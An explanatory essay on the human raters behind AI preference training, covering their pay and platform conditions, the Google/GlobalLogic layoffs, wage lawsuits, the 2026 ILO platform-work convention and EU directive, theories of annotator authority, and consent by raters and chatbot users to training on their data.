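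Others estimated their real hourly pay at about $4 in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These self-reported figures may not be typical, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the workers describe specifically how they lose pay. An on-screen timer records the work, pay drops when a task overruns, and on some projects an unfinished task earns nothing. A man in India compared pairs of chatbot answers for about five hours a day over roughly three days and earned $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended his account for an alleged breach of policy, and he says it paid him nothing.

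Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, calls the work a flexible way to earn additional income and says tens of thousands of contributors earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. The complaints are about hourly pay, which those totals don't show.

Some annotators do value the flexibility. "It's up to me to decide when I work", one contractor told AlgorithmWatch, and the job attracts single mothers and women who look after elderly relatives. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin, interviewed a woman who listed all the difficulties of platform work and then said she was free. Some of Wallis's interviewees saw online work as security in an economic crisis, though others pointed out that it could stop any day.

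This is a good argument against fixed shifts, which would take that freedom away, but not against paying for training. A vendor could pay people for every hour they spend on a project and still let them choose when to work.

### What the platforms offer

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, gave 16 online work platforms scores out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The team read the platforms' terms, asked managers for evidence and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, though it didn't try to make the survey representative. It awarded a point only where it found clear evidence, so a missing point doesn't prove that a platform treats people badly.

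Several of these platforms have supplied ratings or survey answers described in earlier sections. The 16 included Remotasks but not Outlier, another Scale AI platform.

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Pays for all completed work | Pays at least the local minimum wage | Offers a proper appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
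| Appen | 3 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Remotasks | 2 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Upwork | 1 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Translated supplied the non-English ratings for HelpSteer3-Preference, so a vendor can apparently meet most of these standards and still win work from a large AI developer. Standards can also change quickly. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms of service. Part of the increase may reflect better paperwork, because Fairwork gives credit for written policies, but workers can at least cite a written policy in a dispute.

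None of the 16 earned the point for collective bargaining or governance. Labour advocates consider this the central gap, and the arithmetic of training supports them. When 700 of 1,000 people prefer goldfish poem A, one person's refusal lowers the odds multiplier from 5.44 to 5.43. Defenders of accepted terms infer from this that a single rater is owed very little. But if 300 of those 700 people withheld their ratings together, the multiplier would fall to (400/300)², or about 1.8. The developer would notice that change, so raters could have a lot of leverage as a group.

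Raters are hard to organise, however. Data workers mostly don't know one another, unlike delivery riders, who meet in the street, the sociologist Milagros Miceli told AlgorithmWatch. Outlier also makes its annotators sign non-disclosure agreements and often hides the client behind a code name, so many of them don't know which developer they would be bargaining with.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

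Google relies on thousands of contractors to evaluate, edit and rewrite its Gemini chatbot's answers. They work for GlobalLogic, which Hitachi owns, and for other suppliers. In August 2025, more than 200 of them were laid off without warning in at least two rounds, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025).

The contractors were already in dispute over pay. HR Grapevine (2025), drawing on WIRED's interviews, reports that "super raters" earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic hired them directly and $18 to $22 if they came through a subcontractor. Workers accused the company of replacing experienced people with lower-paid ones. According to Particle.news' *GlobalLogic Cuts Over 200 AI Raters on Google Projects*, at least two filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to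 organise, alleging that they had lost their jobs for speaking up.

Raters also told WIRED that they feared they were "being set up to replace themselves" (Business Standard, 2025). Internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to build a system that would rate answers automatically. Such a system is essentially a reward model, which always stands in for its raters during training, but this one would reportedly have taken over the rest of their work too.

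In a statement published by the Guardian in September 2025, Google said that suppliers employ the raters, and that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

Google's statement and the raters' account could both be true. A company can collect a rating to measure Gemini and use it to train an automatic rater without ever training Gemini on it. If Google or GlobalLogic later uses the automatic rater's scores to train or select models, the human ratings affect those models indirectly, which the word "directly" in Google's statement does not rule out.

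It is less clear why the raters lost their jobs. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, asked for a reason and heard only that the project was ramping down. The documents suggest there was a plan to automate the work, but they don't show that an automatic rater had replaced anyone by August. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 36% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to replace other people's.

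Labour advocates can argue that asking for consent would hardly have helped. A rater who refused to train the automatic system would presumably have lost the job sooner, and GlobalLogic could have used a colleague's ratings instead. Workers usually win notice, severance pay and a share of the savings by bargaining together. A defender of the contract view could reply that programmers often automate jobs, occasionally including their own, and nobody thinks they deserve a veto. That reply works best for people who know what they are building when they agree to their pay.

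### Lawsuits over pay

Minimum-wage laws mostly protect employees, and Scale AI treats its annotators as independent contractors. But California's "ABC test" classifies a worker as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A data vendor will have particular trouble proving the second condition, because selling annotators' work is its usual business.

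Steve McKinney, a former Outlier annotator, sued Scale AI in December 2024. He alleged that the company had promised him $25 an hour but paid only part of it, took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and cut their pay when tasks exceeded the time limit. Scale AI disputed this but agreed to settle for $12.5 million before trial, without admitting liability. A San Francisco court has given preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers.

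The fund covers Californians who worked for Scale AI, directly or through two other companies, between December 2020 and February 2026. If 10,000 people claimed equal shares, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. The settlement does not decide whether annotators are employees, so other vendors can keep classifying their annotators as contractors until someone sues them.

Annotators brought a similar claim against the vendor Surge AI in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025), but it doesn't seem to have produced a public result. Gazetteer SF reported that the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI that month, on the same day another former worker sued the company over wages.

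### The first treaty on platform work

A treaty might help an annotator in Nairobi, who gets nothing from a settlement in California. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it and the UK abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

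The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (Convention 193, 2026) applies to companies that use automated decision-making systems to organise paid work for clients, whether online or in a particular place. It covers workers "regardless of their classification", so a vendor can't avoid it by calling them contractors. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the work it covers. Outlier would very likely count as a platform, but an outsourcing company whose human managers hand out all the work might not. Users who click on a heart aren't covered, because they aren't paid.

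Three of its rules bear directly on ratings:

- **Automated evaluation.** Before people start work, the platform must tell them and their representatives if it uses automated systems to monitor or evaluate work or to make decisions about it. It must also explain how far these systems affect their conditions and access to work.
- **Human review.** If an automated system makes a significant decision that harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If it withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the engagement, the worker can ask for a review, and the platform must have "appropriate human involvement".
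- **Personal data.** The platform must use workers' data for the legitimate purpose for which it collected them. Workers can ask to see, correct and erase their data, subject to laws on how long companies must keep records.

The man in India whose account Outlier suspended could use the review rule if software made the decision. It wouldn't help him if a manager did, though the convention also prohibits suspensions on discriminatory or unlawful grounds. How much a review would help depends on what "appropriate" means. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a person must be able to look at the facts, listen to the worker and reverse the decision. De Stefano, a labour-law professor, discloses having assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. That reading seems right insofar as rerunning the same software would hardly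 be a review, but it isn't explicit in the convention's text.

The convention's data rule resembles purpose limitation in the GDPR but uses a different test for reuse. It prohibits further uses that are incompatible with "the rights and protections set out in this Convention". De Stefano's example of a prohibited use is a platform searching workers' data for signs of union activity. Under this test, a vendor could probably sell old ratings to a second AI developer, because the sale would interfere with none of those rights. The rule also applies to platforms, not to the developers who buy from them.

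The convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees. Governments need only "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. They must also make sure platforms classify people by how the work is actually done, which raises again the question the California settlement left open.

The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and they must apply it to everyone who does platform work on their territory. By ratifying it, Kenya or India could protect its own annotators even when the vendor is American, which could help with a weakness of the data-protection view. But the convention comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. The ILO ran out of time to finish the non-binding recommendation meant to explain how to carry out the convention.

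### The Platform Work Directive

European Union member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive of 2024 into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) sets out the directive's main requirements. If a platform controls people's work, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss them.

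The directive goes further than the ILO convention on this last point, because it requires a human to make the original decision, whether or not the worker complains. It also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Two other requirements would help annotators organise. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their automated systems, and must provide a private channel for workers to talk to one another. For annotators who have never met a colleague, the channel could matter more than any individual right.

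Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to implement the directive. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few others already had laws covering parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that hadn't published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to use the implementation to weaken existing labour law.

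The annotator in Lyon will have to wait, because France has said it will be late in implementing the directive. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delay over a different directive, but the money doesn't go to the workers.

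Existing law already offers workers some protection. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. An annotator might have a similar complaint if a vendor's software closed their account.

Neither the directive nor the convention gives annotators any say in what a model learns from them. A vendor could pay its annotators well, put a human in charge of every suspension and recognise a union, and the developer could still decide alone which answers they should reward. Labour law also does nothing for the users and programmers who aren't paid for their ratings.

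### Three ideas of what annotators are for

Whether raters should have a say depends on what a developer asks them for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possibilities.

Under the extension model, which earlier supported the contract view, annotators stand in for the designers, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with.

Under the evidence model, annotators know something that designers don't. A pharmacist may know whether a dose is safe, and a cross-section of the public can show what most people find offensive. Designers who ignore this knowledge act irrationally, but that alone does nobody an injustice.

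Under the authority model, annotators settle a question because of who they are, and Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the designers a reason to change the AI model even if the designers think the decision is mistaken.

The wording of a question can indicate which model a developer has in mind. For the goldfish poems, "Which one fits our house style?" asks for extension, "Which one would most readers prefer?" asks for evidence, and "Which of these should the chatbot write?" comes close to asking for a decision. Many real instructions don't make this clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have taken this to mean by the company's standards, the community's or their own. Different readings may explain some of the annotators' disagreement.

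Each model also calls for different raters and a different way of combining their labels. The evidence model has two columns because factual expertise and knowledge of public opinion lead to different choices of both.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant expertise | A representative pool, or people who know the public's views well | A random, representative sample |
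| How to check the labels | Against the designers' own answers | By agreement between annotators | By neither method | By neither method |
| How to combine them | Usually one verdict | Usually one verdict | Keep the share of votes on each side | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

The last row makes a large difference in training. Suppose seven annotators prefer poem A and three prefer B. If the developer keeps the shares, the best-fitting gap between the reward model's scores for the two poems is 0.85. If it records a single verdict for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap is limited only by the length of training and the other pairs in the data. Recording one verdict makes sense if the three dissenters misread the designers' wishes. But if all ten annotators are part of the public whose taste the developer wants to know, a single verdict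 discards the split it was trying to measure.

HelpSteer3-Preference raises the same problem at an earlier stage. In the earlier example, the filter dropped the two annotators out of five who preferred B, which moved the average from a mild −0.8 to a firm −2.3. That is a sensible way to remove noise, but in a vote it would mean throwing out two of the five ballots because they disagreed with the majority.

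Coyne finds all three models in published research. InstructGPT's developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, which fits the extension model. In its early work, Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't filter them by agreement, which is closer to evidence. A method called jury learning goes further towards authority. It models each annotator separately, so someone must openly choose which groups decide a case and in what proportions.

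### Why a hired pool can't speak for the public

Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by the annotators' decisions. An individual annotator does not gain authority just by doing the job.

InstructGPT's contractors met neither condition. There were about 40 of them, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers. Picking them at random would have helped, but 40 people would still have been too few. If 70% of the public prefers poem A, the share who prefer it in a random sample of 40 will typically fall between 56% and 84%. A group that makes up 5% of the population has about a 13% chance of having no one in the sample.

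A bigger pool isn't necessarily more representative. Over 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, but the vendors selected them for their degrees, work experience and languages, not at random from the people who would use the resulting models. It also isn't obvious which population a developer should sample when people in most countries use its chatbot.

A developer could still benefit from suggesting that its raters had decided something. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can launder responsibility. If a company says it left a controversial question to the public, but chose people who agreed with it and dropped those who didn't, it has kept control of the decision while shifting some of the blame. Giving raters real authority has a similar drawback, since it gives the developer an honest reason not to interfere and may leave nobody clearly answerable for the harm a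 model causes. Coyne accepts that this is sometimes a reason to prefer extension.

The condition that designers must agree to be bound also weakens the claim that raters are *owed* a say. If raters have authority only when the developer consents, a developer that never consents has taken nothing from them. Supporters need a further argument, and the obvious one is the democratic argument that decisions with a large effect on the public should belong to the public, not to an arbitrary few designers.

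That argument applies more to some questions than to others. Coyne would leave matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, mostly to the company, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The goldfish poems are a matter of style, so nobody is owed a vote on them. But Coyne recommends binding input from the community on whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed political question. Coyne proposes a separate process for each kind of question, with its own raters and rules. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much weight each process gets.

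The democratic argument for a say doesn't fit easily with the labour argument. Raters who want security need steady work, and a union would protect those who already have it. A representative panel needs new members drawn by lot, like a jury, so its members couldn't make a living from it. The democratic argument therefore favours the public more than current raters.

Dividing the work could satisfy both. Collective Constitutional AI, a variation on Constitutional AI, has a representative outside group choose the principles and a language model apply them. Paid annotators could apply them instead. They would be extending the public's judgement rather than the company's, so they would not need a mandate, but they would need decent pay and a fair way to appeal.

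## Whether raters know what their ratings are for and can refuse

The view that payment and accepted terms are enough depends on raters knowing what they are agreeing to and being able to say no. Otherwise, their agreement justifies much less.

Informed consent has three conditions. The rater has to know what the rating is for, in enough detail to have an opinion about it. They have to be free to refuse, which they aren't if refusing costs them income they need. And they have to be able to withdraw later, with an honest account of what withdrawing can undo.

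*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends similar conditions for messaging services that want to train on their users' data. It says services should ask people to opt in to training, ask this separately from whether they want to use an AI feature, and ask again after a reasonable time. Services should also explain that opting out only affects future training, because a model keeps what it has already learned. These conditions are stricter than most laws and much stricter than GitHub's opt-out.

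### What annotators are told

There seems to be no good estimate of how many annotators know which company their ratings go to, let alone which model or what happens to the ratings afterwards. Surveys of data workers have mostly covered pay and conditions. The survey of Kenyan data workers in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) covered employment ties to large technology companies, but a worker can know that the client is a large company without knowing what a batch of labels is for. The researchers recruited through the messaging channel of a workers' collective, whose members may know more about the industry than other annotators.

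Annotators care about the uses. Of 160 American data workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 74% were concerned about AI spreading disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about the suppression of free speech. These concerns are about AI in general, so they don't show what the workers knew about their own projects. But they suggest some annotators would turn down particular projects if they knew what the projects were.

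Raters often can't know what their ratings are for. Outlier hides many of its clients behind code names. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most of the workers it describes get tasks through global platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, which stand between them and the technology company. Raters who know the client may still not know how their ratings will be used. GlobalLogic's raters knew they were working on Google's products, but the plan to build an automatic rater from their work reportedly appeared in internal documents.

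Developers have a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because a task can reveal an unreleased product. But a vendor could withhold the client's name and still tell annotators whether their ratings will be used to train a model, test one or evaluate the annotators themselves. That would cover most of what annotators need to know, though it wouldn't help those who object to working for a particular company.

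Research papers are a better source on what annotators agree to, because they often describe it. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers hired computer scientists through Upwork. The job offer described the task and the data the researchers would collect, and anyone who took the job "implicitly accepted" an attached agreement. The agreement explains in detail what data the organisation may collect and how it may use them, but the organisation uses the same agreement for all its annotation projects on Upwork.

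The annotators for *PRISM* (2026) worked in a related research lab, and the researchers told them that their labels would calibrate a grading rubric and an AI judge for the project. However, they did the labelling as part of their regular duties, which raises the usual doubt about whether employees can freely refuse.

The arrangements differ most on withdrawal. The consent form in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) lets researchers remove identifiers from Mechanical Turk workers' data and reuse it in later research "without your additional informed consent". The researchers promised not to link worker IDs to answers, and to delete the IDs after payment. This is good for privacy, but a worker who has second thoughts can't point to their own answers.

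By contrast, *A View From Somewhere* (2023), which collected judgements about faces through the same platform, gave its annotators an information sheet and a consent form. They could later write to Sony to revoke their consent entirely or for certain uses. So a large company can let crowdworkers choose which uses to allow, at least for a research dataset.

A right to stop working is a weaker protection. OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes annotators who label disturbing text. Counsellors vetted the annotators, who learned of the risks before they started and could opt out at any point. An annotator who opts out avoids further disturbing text but probably loses the work, and the developer presumably keeps the labels already made.

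### When a label becomes data about the worker

Scientists who experiment on people must meet much stricter rules on consent. In the United States, these rules are called the Common Rule, and they bind institutions that take federal research money or agree to follow them. Under the Common Rule, an ethics board must review research on "human subjects" or confirm that it is exempt. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) examines whether annotators count as human subjects.

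The rule defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them, and uses or analyses it. The data is clearly about the workers if researchers randomly give them different instructions to see which produce better exam questions. If a worker marks the nouns and verbs in a text so that a model can learn grammar, the data comes from the worker but is clearly about the text.

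Kaushik and colleagues argue that workers who label training data in this second way are assistants to the research team rather than its subjects. Researchers sometimes do the same labelling themselves, and an activity's classification shouldn't depend on who does it. A researcher who labels nouns isn't experimenting on herself, so a worker who labels them isn't a subject either. And if producing information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, everyone on a research team would be one.

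Some ethics boards disagree and count almost any interaction that produces publishable data as human-subjects research, and other researchers have suggested treating all crowdworkers as human subjects. The argument from symmetry is also weaker for some preference labels than for grammar labels. The designers could themselves have supplied a label that follows their house style, but if they want to know which goldfish poem the public likes, they can't substitute their own opinion for those of 1,000 readers. Each reader's choice then looks much more like information about that reader.

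A label collected as paid work can also later become data about the worker. Kaushik and colleagues describe three teams that paid crowdworkers to write examples for language-understanding tests, then published the examples with an anonymous code for each worker. A separate team later used the codes to study the workers. It found that models trained on one group's examples did worse on another group's, and it trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. If one team had collected the data and done this analysis, it would have needed ethics review. Because the work was split, possibly neither part needed review, since the first teams didn't analyse the workers and the later team never interacted with them.

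The same thing could easily happen to preference labels. Suppose a university lab pays people to compare chatbots' answers, including 100 pairs on disputed political questions, and publishes the choices with a code for each annotator. A second team sorts the choices by code and finds that annotator 17 picked the more left-wing answer 80 times out of 100. If the answers were otherwise equally good and the annotator had no leaning, the count would nearly always fall between 40 and 60, because the standard deviation is

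$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$$

and 80 is six standard deviations from the expected 50. No single label has changed, but together they now describe annotator 17's politics. The annotator agreed to compare answers, and nobody asked about this.

Leaving out the codes would prevent it, but would also prevent outsiders from checking whether a few people produced most of the labels, which is already a problem with HelpSteer3-Preference. Kaushik and colleagues propose that the rule also cover researchers who *release* such information, so that a board would look at a dataset before publication. A team could still avoid review by splitting its work into two studies without publishing anything in between, so they also want boards to consider related studies together.

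Ethics review is rare in this field, or at least rarely reported. Of 703 crowdsourcing papers at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned a review or an exemption. Even a perfect Common Rule would not cover most commercial annotation, because it doesn't bind a company that takes no federal money and hasn't agreed to follow it. For workers who aren't research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues look to labour law, which somewhat supports the labour advocates' view.

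### Project Lily

When an annotator rates a chatbot's answer to a real user, the task includes what the user wrote. Whether the user agreed to that use of their words is a separate question, and the annotator can't consent on their behalf.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Project Lily. Citing leaked internal documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and to rate and criticise the replies. The leaked material included instruction manuals and Slack channels, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Contractors check that a reply answers the request, and look for condescension, emojis and flattery. The chatbot may say that it found some information, but it must not claim to have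 a human life, such as one as a chef.

The contractors seem to be in a fairly good position to consent. They know what the work is for, and they reportedly earn over $50 an hour, more than three times the median pay in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey. But one complained that the instructions keep changing and often contradict one another.

Users are in a worse position than raters. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users don't know people read their chats. This is one person's guess, but it fits what surveys have found about users' knowledge of training.

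OpenAI relies partly on a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information automatically before contractors see a conversation. Constantin reports that OpenAI, in its description of the model, acknowledges that it can make mistakes, overlook unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that sensitive details can get through. A better filter would make users harder to identify, but it wouldn't settle whether they consent to contractors reading their conversations. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a miscarriage may not want a stranger to read it, even if the stranger doesn't know her name.

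OpenAI discloses in *How OpenAI handles data in consumer services* that authorised staff and service providers may read users' content to improve its models "unless you have opted out", and that it may send "select portions" to outside companies for annotation. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Tech Times UK described a similar policy on access two days after the leak, so the disclosure wasn't simply a response to the lawsuits. But when 404 Media asked where OpenAI told users that humans might read their chats, the company didn't answer until after publication, and then pointed to a help page.

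A help page is a poor place to disclose that people read chats, because users will look there only if they already suspect it. Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats, so disclosing this in the product is evidently practical.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action within days of the leak, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI can point to its policy and its opt-out, so the case may partly depend on whether a notice that few people read counts as informing users.

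A second suit concerns people who may be too young to consent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) reports that a parent sued OpenAI on 13 October 2026 on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law, and that a child can open an account just by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue". A parent can control whether OpenAI trains on a teenager's chats, but only if their accounts are linked. If the plaintiffs are right about the terms, a better notice wouldn't be enough, because a child's agreement wouldn't count even if the child understood it fully.

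### What users know about training

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports survey answers from about 900 chatbot users. About 54% didn't know that their data could be used to improve a model, 36% did, and 10% didn't believe that it was. Asked whether they could opt out, 76.5% weren't sure. The questions were about training on inputs in general, so the figures for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be different. People who click a thumb probably expect the company to see the rating, but may not realise that it also receives the whole conversation.

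Users' posts show how consent can fail. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints from social media, one person had only just learned that a platform had supplied two years of comments for training. Another had to send screenshots proving that the company's models held their personal information before they could opt out. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a ChatGPT user who couldn't follow the guides to opting out because OpenAI had renamed the setting from "chat history and model training" to "improve the model for everyone". Another user reported that a policy update had switched sharing back on, though nobody seems to have checked whether it did. People post when something has gone wrong, so these complaints can't show how common the problems are.

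The new name for that setting matters because wording may affect whether people opt out. In a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), one participant saw the training option and said "I would opt out of this", but decided to keep sharing after reading a description modelled on ChatGPT's. The description may have corrected a misunderstanding or just been persuasive, but in either case the company that wants the data writes such descriptions.

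### Opt-out rates and defaults

If few people opt out, a developer can argue that most users don't mind. None of the large developers appears to publish its opt-out rate, and the available studies provide only rough evidence of it. In the student study, four participants opted out and five kept the default, mostly without giving a reason, but the researchers had shown them the option.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use, covering people who talk to chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants shown a training opt-out, 14% said they had used one in such conversations. Participants were substantially less willing to use a chatbot with a training opt-out than one that let them delete their chats. Many found the opt-out confusing, and some spoke of betrayal. An opt-out also reminds people that training happens,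 which gives a company a commercial reason not to display it prominently.

An opt-out rate of 14% is hard to interpret, even if it holds for users generally, because it could mean that most people accept training or that most people who know they have a choice refuse it. If everyone knows about the setting, 86% have decided to leave training on. But in the survey of about 900 people, at most 23.5% could have known that they were able to opt out. If 23.5% of the users in the 14% figure knew, about 60% of those who knew opted out. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the 60% is only an illustration, not an estimate.

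The default also affects what a company can infer from silence. Websites are a clear example, although their owners aren't raters. A site can carry a machine-readable request that AI developers not train on its content. *Who sets the consent signal* (2026) found that a single platform's default accounted for about three quarters of the opt-outs on lists of Czech and Slovak sites. Most of those sites' owners may never have thought about AI training. A default can also produce agreement that nobody chose.

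Opting in may not always be better. *FATE in MMLA* (2024) reports interviews with 14 students whose data the researchers had collected on an opt-out basis during a classroom simulation. Eleven preferred that arrangement, mainly because it took little effort. One said they probably wouldn't have taken part if they had needed to opt in, so the data would have been missing someone who had no objection. But all 14 had already taken part, and the study had nothing to do with training chatbots. One of them also wanted an "informed opt-out", where people know what happens if they do nothing, and the survey results suggest that most chatbot users don't have one.

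A company could run an experiment to test whether users who leave training on accept it or just never change the setting. It could randomly assign new users to have training on by default, off by default, or to choose before they start, then compare how many end up sharing their data. If nearly everyone who has to choose says yes, having training on by default does little harm. If half say no, a company that trains on everyone who stays silent is using a lot of data from people who would have refused.

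Anthropic may already have some of the evidence. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) notes that until September 2025 the company trained on chats only if a user had "explicitly opted in". It then made every active user accept or refuse such training. It must know how many agreed under each system, but it doesn't seem to have published either number.

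## Whether a rating given for one purpose is valid for another

People may rate differently depending on what they think a rating is for, so a rating given for one purpose may be inaccurate for another, even if every rater understands and agrees to the new use. For example, a supervisor may give an employee's work a 4 out of 5 instead of the 2 it deserves because a 2 would cost the employee her bonus. If the company later trains a chatbot on that 4, the training data will overstate the quality of the work.

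### Choices that people make to train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people act differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer. But people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

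In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. About half the players learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. These players rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but about as many of the fair ones.

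The players may just have wanted a more generous opponent next time, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would only play against other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the players who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

The reported test statistics and group sizes give a rough size for the effect:

$$d = t\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

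where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. In the first experiment t was 2.62, with groups of 110 and 103, so d is about 0.36. In the second it is about 0.62 for players who would meet the AI and 0.69 for those who wouldn't. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, a random player from the training group accepts fewer unfair offers than a random control player about 60% of the time at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end. That is a moderate effect, and the sacrifice was small. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen round at 5% of its value, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost a player at most 15 cents.

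*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same pattern across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the webcam icon in one experiment in case players were only reacting to feeling watched, and the effect remained.

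The change also lasted when players came back two or three days later. They were told that their choices would no longer train anything, but they kept rejecting unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though a few minutes of play is not much time to form one, and some players may have repeated what they did the first time. An annotator who moves from a training task to an evaluation task might likewise keep rating the first way, but nobody seems to have tested this with preference labels.

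The players' aim is less clear. Kool suggested in WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that they might not have been thinking about the future at all. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports him. In it, the AI was learning to respond to offers that players would make in a later session. A calculating player who expected to face the AI would have accepted every low offer, both to collect the money and to teach the AI to accept low offers too. The players rejected unfair offers anyway, which looks more like a gut reaction than a plan to teach the AI.

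The effect also depends on whether people read what they agree to. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants opted into AI training, but most of them chose not to read how the training would use their choices. Those who opted in without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Longer explanations had no more effect than short ones. The readers chose to read, so they may already have differed from the others. But if reading does change behaviour, a dataset collected under a consent form mixes two kinds of rating, and the developer can't separate them without a record of who read the form.

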